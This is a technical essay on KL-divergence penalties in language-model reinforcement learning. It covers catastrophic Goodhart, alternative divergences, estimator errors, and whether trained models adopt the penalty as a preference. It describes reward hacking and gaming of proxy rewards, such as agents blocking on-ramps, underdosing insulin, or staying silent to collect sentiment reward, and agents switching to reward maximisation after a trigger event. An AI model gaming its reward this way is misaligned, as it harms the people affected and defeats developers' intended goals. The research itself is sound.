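Whether the agent makes the change depends on the reward. The tilted policy multiplies the event's odds by exp(extra reward/β). An event with a reward 10β higher than the alternatives stays rare, at about one in 45,000. At 16.1β its probability reaches 1%, and at 25β it reaches 98.6%. The penalty therefore protects well against rare events when all rewards lie within a few multiples of β, but poorly when a rare output can get a far higher reward than the rest.

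### What a small divergence bounds

Closeness of policies does limit how far the probability of any consequence can move. The divergence between two policies' consequences can't exceed the divergence between the policies, because the part of the penalty that concerns the choice of actions is never negative. For a single event E, this gives

|π(E) − π0(E)| ≤ √(KL/2).

This follows from holding π0(E) fixed and varying π(E) = p. The divergence between the two policies' distributions over whether E occurs is zero, with zero slope, when p = π0(E). Its second derivative in p is 1/(p(1−p)), which is at least 4, so the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. In the A/B case, this limits the change in probability to 0.236, and the actual change is 0.231.

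This limit says little about rare events. With 0.151 nats it allows any probability to rise by 0.275. A sharper limit for rare events is

π(E) ≤ (KL + log 2)/log(1/π0(E)),

which gives 4.1% for the one-in-a-billion event.

By the same reasoning, the expected value of a quantity that always lies between 0 and M changes by at most M·√(KL/2). A divergence of 0.151 can therefore change an average score out of 10 by at most 2.75. But if the one-in-a-billion event does a billion units of harm, expected harm is 1 under the reference and 10 million after the agent raises the event's probability to 1%. That increase is within the limit of 275 million, but the limit is too high to be reassuring.

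The agent can also drop useful behaviors with little penalty. If the reference policy π0 asks a person for confirmation in 10% of runs, the agent can stop asking entirely with a KL divergence of only 0.105 nats. The penalty completely rules out only events that π0 already rules out.

All these limits use the total divergence over a run. Even 0.001 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 steps.

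### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A very high reward for a rare output may be a mistake. Developers usually train on a learned reward, which equals an output's true utility V plus some error X. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty limits the damage from X. Their answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a.

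Their main theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an expected reward above any chosen target and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t. This raises the expected reward by about c or more. The divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the probability that an output from the reference policy has a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

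We can work this out for a heavy-tailed power law, P(t) = 1/t³, and a light-tailed exponential, P(t) = exp(−t). In every row below, expected reward rises by about 10 or more.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.151 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

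The first power-law entry is for the same one-in-a-billion event as before. Further out in that tail, the same gain in reward requires almost no KL divergence. A heavy-tailed reward also makes the normalising sum Z infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no best policy.

The policies in the proof behave like the reference policy in nearly every run and produce an extreme error in the rest. If the true utility V is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than under the reference policy, while measured reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They note that other policies also score highly, and that what happens in practice depends on training.

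When the tails are light, a small divergence allows only a small rise in expected reward. If V and X are also independent and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

The guarantee depends heavily on the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. In their counterexample, utility V has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with mean zero when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet selecting outputs with ever higher measured reward brings average utility back to zero, because the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large errors.

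They then measured the rewards from two open reward models. A small model built on Pythia 1.4B scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the rewards looked roughly normal. Starling 7B-alpha gave an ambiguous result on random sequences, but its rewards for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat again looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise expected reward by only 0.026.

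These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Even so, other researchers had found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback works. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a capped reward is wrong when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

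### Penalties that respond more to rare events

Later work mostly replaces the KL divergence. One alternative is the χ² divergence,

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ (π(x) − π0(x))²/π0(x),

which divides by the reference probability instead of taking a logarithm. Raising the one-in-a-billion event to 1% gives a χ² divergence of about 100,000. In the last power-law row of the table, the KL divergence has fallen to 0.0003 but χ² has risen to 100 million. It also limits unbounded quantities, since an expected value can change by at most √χ² times the quantity's standard deviation under the reference.

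*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that KL penalties are too weak when a model learns from a fixed set of preference data, and proposes χ² for that setting. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies the idea to choosing among sampled outputs. With a penalty of β times half the χ² divergence, the best policy is

π(x) = π0(x)·max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows in proportion to reward rather than exponentially. To bring the one-in-a-billion event up to 1%, its extra reward would have to be about 10 million β, compared with 16.1β under the KL penalty.

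In the A/B case, this agent emits A with probability 0.75 when β = 1 and always emits A when β is 0.5 or less. But if the two outputs have equal reward, it still prefers emitting each with probability 0.5 to always emitting the same one, so changing the divergence does not restore independence.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, a family that approaches KL at one end and includes log(1 + χ²), which is 11.5 nats for the one-in-a-billion event. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps expected reward finite for a class of heavy tails that a KL limit doesn't control. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on a reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties made the trained reward agree better with a more trusted one than the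 KL penalty did.

Extra caution is a disadvantage when the reward is accurate. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore estimates the shape of the reward distribution for each prompt and uses it to choose a penalty between KL and χ². The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. However, its rewards have a maximum, and it uses "heavy tail" to mean that many outputs score close to that maximum, so the results don't bear directly on the theorem about unbounded errors.

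### A reference that imitates people

In the cases so far, the reference has been trustworthy. A language model's reference is usually a model trained to predict what people write, and developers want the language model to behave much as those people would. The central claim of *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is that staying close to the reference may not produce that behaviour.

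Training an imitator keeps KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small. Neither limits KL(agent‖people). Suppose people never take some action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(people‖imitator) is 0.010 and KL(agent‖imitator) is zero, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

An ideal Bayesian imitator would make such mistakes mainly in new situations. It considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is a slightly longer one in which people behave the same way until some event E first happens, then switch to maximising the agent's reward. The two make the same predictions before E, so data from before E can't separate them. If the switch adds n bits to the program, the imitator keeps giving the switching hypotheses at least 2⁻ⁿ times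 the weight of the originals. An agent that follows the switched behaviour then has a divergence of at most n·log 2 nats from the imitator.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues bounds n by the lengths of three programs plus a constant. The programs compute the reward, recognise the event, and compute a number that determines how close the agent gets to the maximum. If they add up to 100 bits, the total penalty is at most 69 nats for the rest of the agent's life. As with building a successor, the agent incurs the penalty once, while the gain can grow with the number of future decisions. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and a further result shows that this process is slower than any computable function that grows without limit.

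No one can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a conversation of up to 256 tokens, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and a neutral reply earned 0.5. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

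The agents learned to say nothing, since an empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply, which counts as neutral. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its KL budget early to start the silence and switched to single line spacing to fit in more replies. After that, staying silent added very little penalty. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the reference's conversations to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

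A budget of 20 nats is generous, since it lets an agent do with certainty what the reference does once in 485 million conversations. The 10-nat result is more informative because that budget corresponds to one in 22,026, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour is further from people's than from the imitator's. The theorem also requires near-optimal behaviour to be generally simple, which the experiment doesn't test.

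Current models are much stronger than Mixtral and may be better at ruling out silent teachers. But even if the behaviour were a thousand times rarer under the reference, the penalty for adopting it with certainty would increase by only 6.9 nats.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes the people being imitated, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Any agent is then at least as close to the people as it is to the imitator. Nobody knew how to build a practical version when the paper was written, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

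### Penalising the states the agent visits

Small changes in action probabilities can also accumulate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares penalties on actions with penalties on the occupancy measure, which is the share of time, discounted by γ, that an agent spends in each state or taking each action there.

In a simplified version of Laidlaw and colleagues' counterexample, an agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of taking an action that moves it permanently to a bad one. A policy that doubles that chance diverges from the original by only 0.004 nats per step, but with γ = 0.99 it cuts the share of time spent in the good state from about a half to a third. They use this effect to prove that no penalty on the average per-step divergence, for KL or a wide class of alternatives, can guarantee that a higher penalised score means a better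 true result.

For occupancy they prove a positive result. Suppose the training reward and the true reward have correlation ρ over the states and actions that the reference visits. Measure each reward's gain over the reference in standard deviations. If the agent goes nowhere that the reference never goes, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·(training gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)),

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. A positive right-hand side guarantees a real improvement, though in some environments no policy can make it positive.

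They tested the penalties in five environments, each with a training reward that an agent could exploit:

- In a traffic simulator, the training reward was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked motorway on-ramps.
- In a pandemic simulator, the training reward left out the political cost of restrictions.
- In a glucose simulator, it favoured cheap insulin treatment over patients' health.
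- For a language model, a small reward model supplied the training reward and a larger one the true reward.
- In a grid world, a robot watering tomatoes also earned training reward for standing where every tomato merely appeared to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

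| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The glucose result shows the advantage most clearly. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the action probabilities but takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The language model's two KL figures are equal by definition, because it gives a single response to a prompt and there are no later states for its actions to affect. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

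Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that choosing the best coefficient required knowing the true reward. They also found that agents trained by this method still visited states and actions that the reference never did, which the theorem excludes. The method uses a second network to estimate how far occupancy has moved, and training that network longer greatly reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues then trained agents against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. These agents had better worst-case results than the earlier method's, as their training intended, and remained competitive on true reward.

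Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report less encouraging results in a follow-up, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In four grid worlds, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited the reward and a policy trained on the true reward. They checked whether any coefficient for an occupancy penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. With one way of turning the learned values into policies, some coefficient worked in all ten runs in one environment and in none in the other three. With another, the success rate ranged from 0 to 60%. If good behaviour is as far from the reference as the exploit is, no coefficient can favour it, since the exploit earns more training reward. Opryshko and colleagues ranked finished policies rather than training new ones, and they were arguing for a rival method. In their tomato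 task, some coefficient worked in at most 30% of runs, so the strong tomato result above may depend on the choice of reference.

An occupancy penalty is closer to a preference over outcomes because it depends on where the agent's actions lead. In the earlier example with two routes to consequence X, a KL penalty on the resulting states alone no longer depends on whether the agent alternates between the routes or always uses one. It is 0.059β in both cases.

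The penalty is still not an expected utility. Expected reward is linear in occupancy because each state contributes its reward times the share of time spent there. The divergence is not linear, so the agent can prefer to split its time between two equally good states rather than spend it all in either one, as in the equal-reward example. Kwa and colleagues note that the rare-event problem also returns when the divergence is KL.

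Training against the worst consistent reward gives the penalty a clearer purpose, since each candidate reward assigns fixed values to states and actions. The agent stays near the reference because it doesn't know which candidate is right. But an agent that plans for the worst case isn't maximizing expected utility, and the same was true of the earlier agent that guards against an opponent.

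## Checking whether a trained model has the penalised objective

The tests so far assume an agent that ranks its options by reward minus the KL penalty. With language models, developers put the penalty in the training loss, which an optimiser reduces by adjusting the network's weights, and nothing computes the penalty after training ends. A planner would instead compute reward minus penalty at every decision and act on the result. *Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control* (2020) sets up such an objective, with the divergence at each state measured between a local policy and a learned one. A third possibility is that training gives a model the penalised objective as a preference, including a preference for staying close to its reference.

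Coherence arguments concern what an agent chooses given its preferences, so they apply to the planner and to the model with the acquired preference, but not to a training loss, which makes no choices. A planner accepts about half of the thousand bad trades because refusing them all would incur a larger penalty. A trained model with the same probabilities loses the same reward, but it may have no such penalty to avoid.

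### How training code applies the penalty

A language model can produce far too many texts for anyone to calculate the divergence exactly, so training code estimates it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates. Let w be the reference probability of a sampled output divided by its current probability. K1 is −log w, and K3 is w − 1 − log w. At the tilted policy in the A/B case with β = 1, they take these values:

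| Estimate | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.380 | −0.620 | 0.111 |
| K3 | 0.064 | 0.239 | 0.111 |

Both averages equal the true divergence, and K3 varies less from sample to sample.

The code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number attached to each sampled text. In the loss, the code differentiates the estimate but leaves out how new weights also change which texts the model will produce. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes subtracting the estimate from the reward as traditional for training on human feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds it to the loss, which is standard in GRPO, a method that scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another.

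An estimate with the right average can still push the weights in the wrong direction. Shah and colleagues show that, of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives the true gradient of the penalty. Working out the other gradients for the A/B case shows what each would do with β = 1:

| Combination | What training then maximises | Final probability of A | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
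|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) | 0.731 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | E[r] | 1 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) + β·KL(π0‖π) | 1 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | E[r] − β·KL(π0‖π) | 0.707 | Stable |

Putting K3 in the loss, the usual choice with GRPO, reverses the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The difference between 0.731 and 0.707 is small, but it grows as β falls. At β = 0.1, B has a probability of 0.005% under the intended objective and 4.8% with K3 in the loss. A developer can therefore state one objective in a paper and train on another.

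The choice and placement of the KL estimator also affect performance. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on other sciences for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, also found that one common implementation does not enforce the penalty, whatever the value of β.

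Another error arises when the samples come from a slightly older version of the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects K3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. Without this correction, a sampled token that is a thousand times less likely under the current model than under the reference gets a weight of about a thousand, which makes the updates noisy and can destabilise training.

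### Why training may stop short of the best policy

Even with the correct gradient, a finite training run may end far from π*. The network may be unable to represent π*, the samples may miss the best outputs, or the developer may stop too early. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that training for longer can be impractical. They study REINFORCE, the basic method of following the gradient of expected reward, on a problem with a single prompt where the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six.

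Expected reward rises throughout the run, but the probability of the best response first becomes exponentially small, as probability moves to responses that are good but not best. The gradient towards the best response then almost vanishes. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε, so quartering ε doubles the exponent. This happens even with exact gradients. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-maximum reward pulls the model back strongly only after the best response has nearly disappeared.

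Huang and colleagues recommend periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy. If each round of training reached its best policy, the policy after n rounds would be proportional to π0(x)·exp(n·r(x)/β), which is the tilted policy for the original reference with a penalty coefficient of β/n. In the A/B case, the probability of A would be 0.731 after one round, 0.881 after two, 0.953 after three and 0.99995 after ten. Repeated resets therefore move the policy towards plain reward maximisation, even if the penalty is strong in every round.

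Keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/n in round n gives the same sequence of best policies as resetting the reference each round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two methods and finds that resets work better. If training had reached the best policy in each round, both methods would have produced the same model. The difference is evidence that the finished model depends on the path training takes as well as on the objective.

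### What current training recipes do

Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. DAPO scored 50 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30 for the standard method, but its published breakdown of the improvement does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

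*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares β = 0.001 with β = 0 in the second stage of training a seven-billion-parameter model. With the penalty, the model's divergence from the reference fell quickly towards zero and its AIME score largely stopped improving. The developers used β = 0 for all their released models.

Even a coefficient of 0.001 can produce a large penalty on a long answer, because the penalty adds up across tokens. If an answer has 10,000 tokens and the model diverges from the reference by 0.05 nats on each, the total divergence is 500 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1.

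Other developers give different reasons for dropping the penalty:

- *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that removing it permits freer updates and causes neither instability nor over-optimisation.
- *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs. It sets β to zero because the starting model rarely answers quickly or stops early, so a penalty would discourage the behaviour that the training is meant to find.
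- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removes it because the trained model and the reference would not both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

The last case shows that a missing penalty need not reflect any view about what the model should prefer.

The penalty is still common, though. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes successful recipes both with and without it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a wider survey, finds that most of the papers it covers include a penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps one because it maintains variety and stabilises long runs, but resets the reference when the penalty starts to dominate the loss. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers vary the penalty's strength by subject and find that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

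Removing the penalty can also harm training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its errors increased during training. The penalty in that paper was for diverging from the model that had produced the latest samples, so it limited the size of each update and did not tie the model to its original behaviour. Shah and colleagues likewise found that a penalty could stabilise training when the samples came from a model several updates old.

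Reasoning tasks often have answers that a program can check, which leaves less room for errors in the reward. The case for a KL penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus when training language models to summarise posts. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every version with the entropy bonus over-optimised the reward and failed to beat the starting model, whereas a KL penalty gave good results even at a higher learning rate. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty only if the reference policy is uniform, and a language model's reference policy is not. Two of their KL-penalised runs differed only in β, and one performed well while the other over-optimised.

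In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers first use reinforcement learning to train specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields. They then train the final model to minimise a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten specialists, with no reward term. If a model's objective were always whatever its last loss measured, this model's objective would be to resemble the specialists, and would not depend on whether its answers were right.

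### Whether a training signal becomes a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a model trained on a reward need not have that reward as its objective. Reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the computations that led to an action. The eventual objective depends on which computations were active when the model received reward, and those computations need not represent reward.

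The argument applies at least as well to a penalty. When a trained language model answers a question, its input contains neither β nor the reference's probabilities. In the A/B case, the updates from reward and penalty cancel when A has probability 0.731, so training leaves the probability there. The model can keep choosing A 73.1% of the time without preferring that frequency to any other.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, by Turner and Einhorn, gives an example in which the tilted policy appears without any penalty. Standard methods compare an action's reward with the average reward predicted for that situation, so an action that beats the average keeps gaining probability, even after the model has received the same reward many times. Turner's method instead compares the reward with the one already predicted for that action, so the updates stop once the reward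 is predictable. In a simple table of action values, each action's log-weight rises in total by its reward. With two actions that start at equal probability and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better action ends with a probability of 0.731.

This matches the penalised agent's best policy exactly, although neither the reward nor the loss includes a divergence. The result did not clearly hold for a network. When Einhorn trained a small transformer on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the policy kept mixing its moves, but the results varied between runs and the policy may have been drifting towards uniform randomness.

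Some readers objected that a model should stop mixing actions when one is clearly better. For example, it should not have even a small probability of committing a murder when it could save a life instead. Turner replied that reward does not have to indicate which action is best, and that limited reinforcement can be enough to produce a model that reasons correctly. This reply defends the new update rule but does not show which objective any particular model has.

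A more serious objection to Turner's argument is that long training on varied tasks selects for networks that score well on all of them, and a network that infers what the developers are rewarding may outperform one with a collection of habits. Such a network could come to pursue reward itself. By the same reasoning, it could learn to predict the reference's behaviour and weigh departures from it, which should not be hard for a model that began as a copy of the reference. Turner's argument also does not cover a planner that computes reward explicitly, because the objective is part of that planner's decision procedure.

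Selection during training is a much weaker reason to expect a model to learn the penalty as an objective than to expect it to learn the reward. When β = 0, training does not favour staying close to the reference. When the reference is periodically reset, a preference for staying close to one version would stop being useful after the next reset. The case for a learned penalty is strongest when the reference is fixed and the penalty is large. Even then, a network can get the same training score by learning suitable probabilities for each situation, without representing a penalty.

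### Measuring preferences in language models

Whether a model has stable preferences is partly an empirical question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each question, the model had to say which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, it preferred. They repeated the questions with the outcomes in the opposite order and combined the answers.

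They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability of preferring x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If one set of utilities predicts the choices well, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

The fit was better in larger models. The largest models had preference cycles in less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the prizes, as the expected-utility theorem requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Linear predictors could also recover the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. This suggests that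 the ranking is more than an artefact of the answers, but it does not show that the models use the ranking to decide.

The method has weaknesses. Models state preferences between described outcomes without having to give anything up. The forced choice rules out answers such as "neither" or "it depends", which would reveal gaps in the ranking. The Thurstonian model also treats inconsistent answers as noise around a stable utility, so a good fit does not explain why the answers vary.

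Averaging the choice probabilities from the two orders can understate the strength of a preference. Suppose a model would choose x over y with probability 0.731 if it had no bias towards either letter. Suppose also that it is nine times as likely to answer "A" as "B" when the outcomes are equally good. It then chooses x with probability 0.961 when x is option A and 0.232 when x is option B, for an average of 0.596. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 0.731.

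One of the paper's results also counts against full coherence. GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, so a given extra delay mattered much less when both payments were far in the future. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones. An agent that applies such a curve afresh each day can prefer the larger, later payment a month in advance, then switch to the smaller one when it becomes available. Repeated reversals like this are the problem described in coherence arguments, and a ranking of outcomes at a single moment does not reveal them. Similarly, an agent could rank all 500 outcomes without a cycle and still repeatedly make and abandon plans.

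### What the measurements can show about the penalty

A penalised agent could pass most of these tests. If its reference gives both answers equal probability, it chooses x over y with odds of exp((r(x) − r(y))/β). The resulting choice probabilities are so close to Thurstonian ones that the fitted model would describe them well. In the A/B case, the fitted model would show a stable preference for A with some noise, even though the agent mixes because its objective favours it. The agent's majority choices would also contain no cycles, because it ranks outcomes by reward.

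The lottery test does not distinguish the two possibilities, because a model with the penalised objective could still come close to expected utility on every lottery Mazeika and colleagues used. In these lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the environment supplies the randomness. An agent with a per-step KL penalty satisfies independence for such gambles and violates it only when the agent itself randomises between options.

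Mazeika and colleagues did not vary the KL penalty in their study. Their models differ in size, data and training method, so we can't tell from the trend with scale whether a KL penalty makes preferences more or less coherent. They suspect that the growing similarity between models' utilities comes from overlapping pre-training data. If so, a KL penalty might help preserve preferences already present in the reference model without adding a preference for staying near it.

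A more informative experiment would be to train several copies of one model with different values of β, including zero, and then ask them questions that a penalised agent would answer unusually. For example, a penalised agent values a 0.731 chance of A less when it must choose A with that probability itself than when someone else runs the lottery, and with a rescaled reference it would give up some reward to have B removed from the menu. A copy that merely learned to answer A 73.1% of the time has no reason to do either. The test would be more convincing if the model had to give up a reward it had learned to pursue, since it might otherwise repeat what people say about such choices, and if the effect grew with the β used in training.
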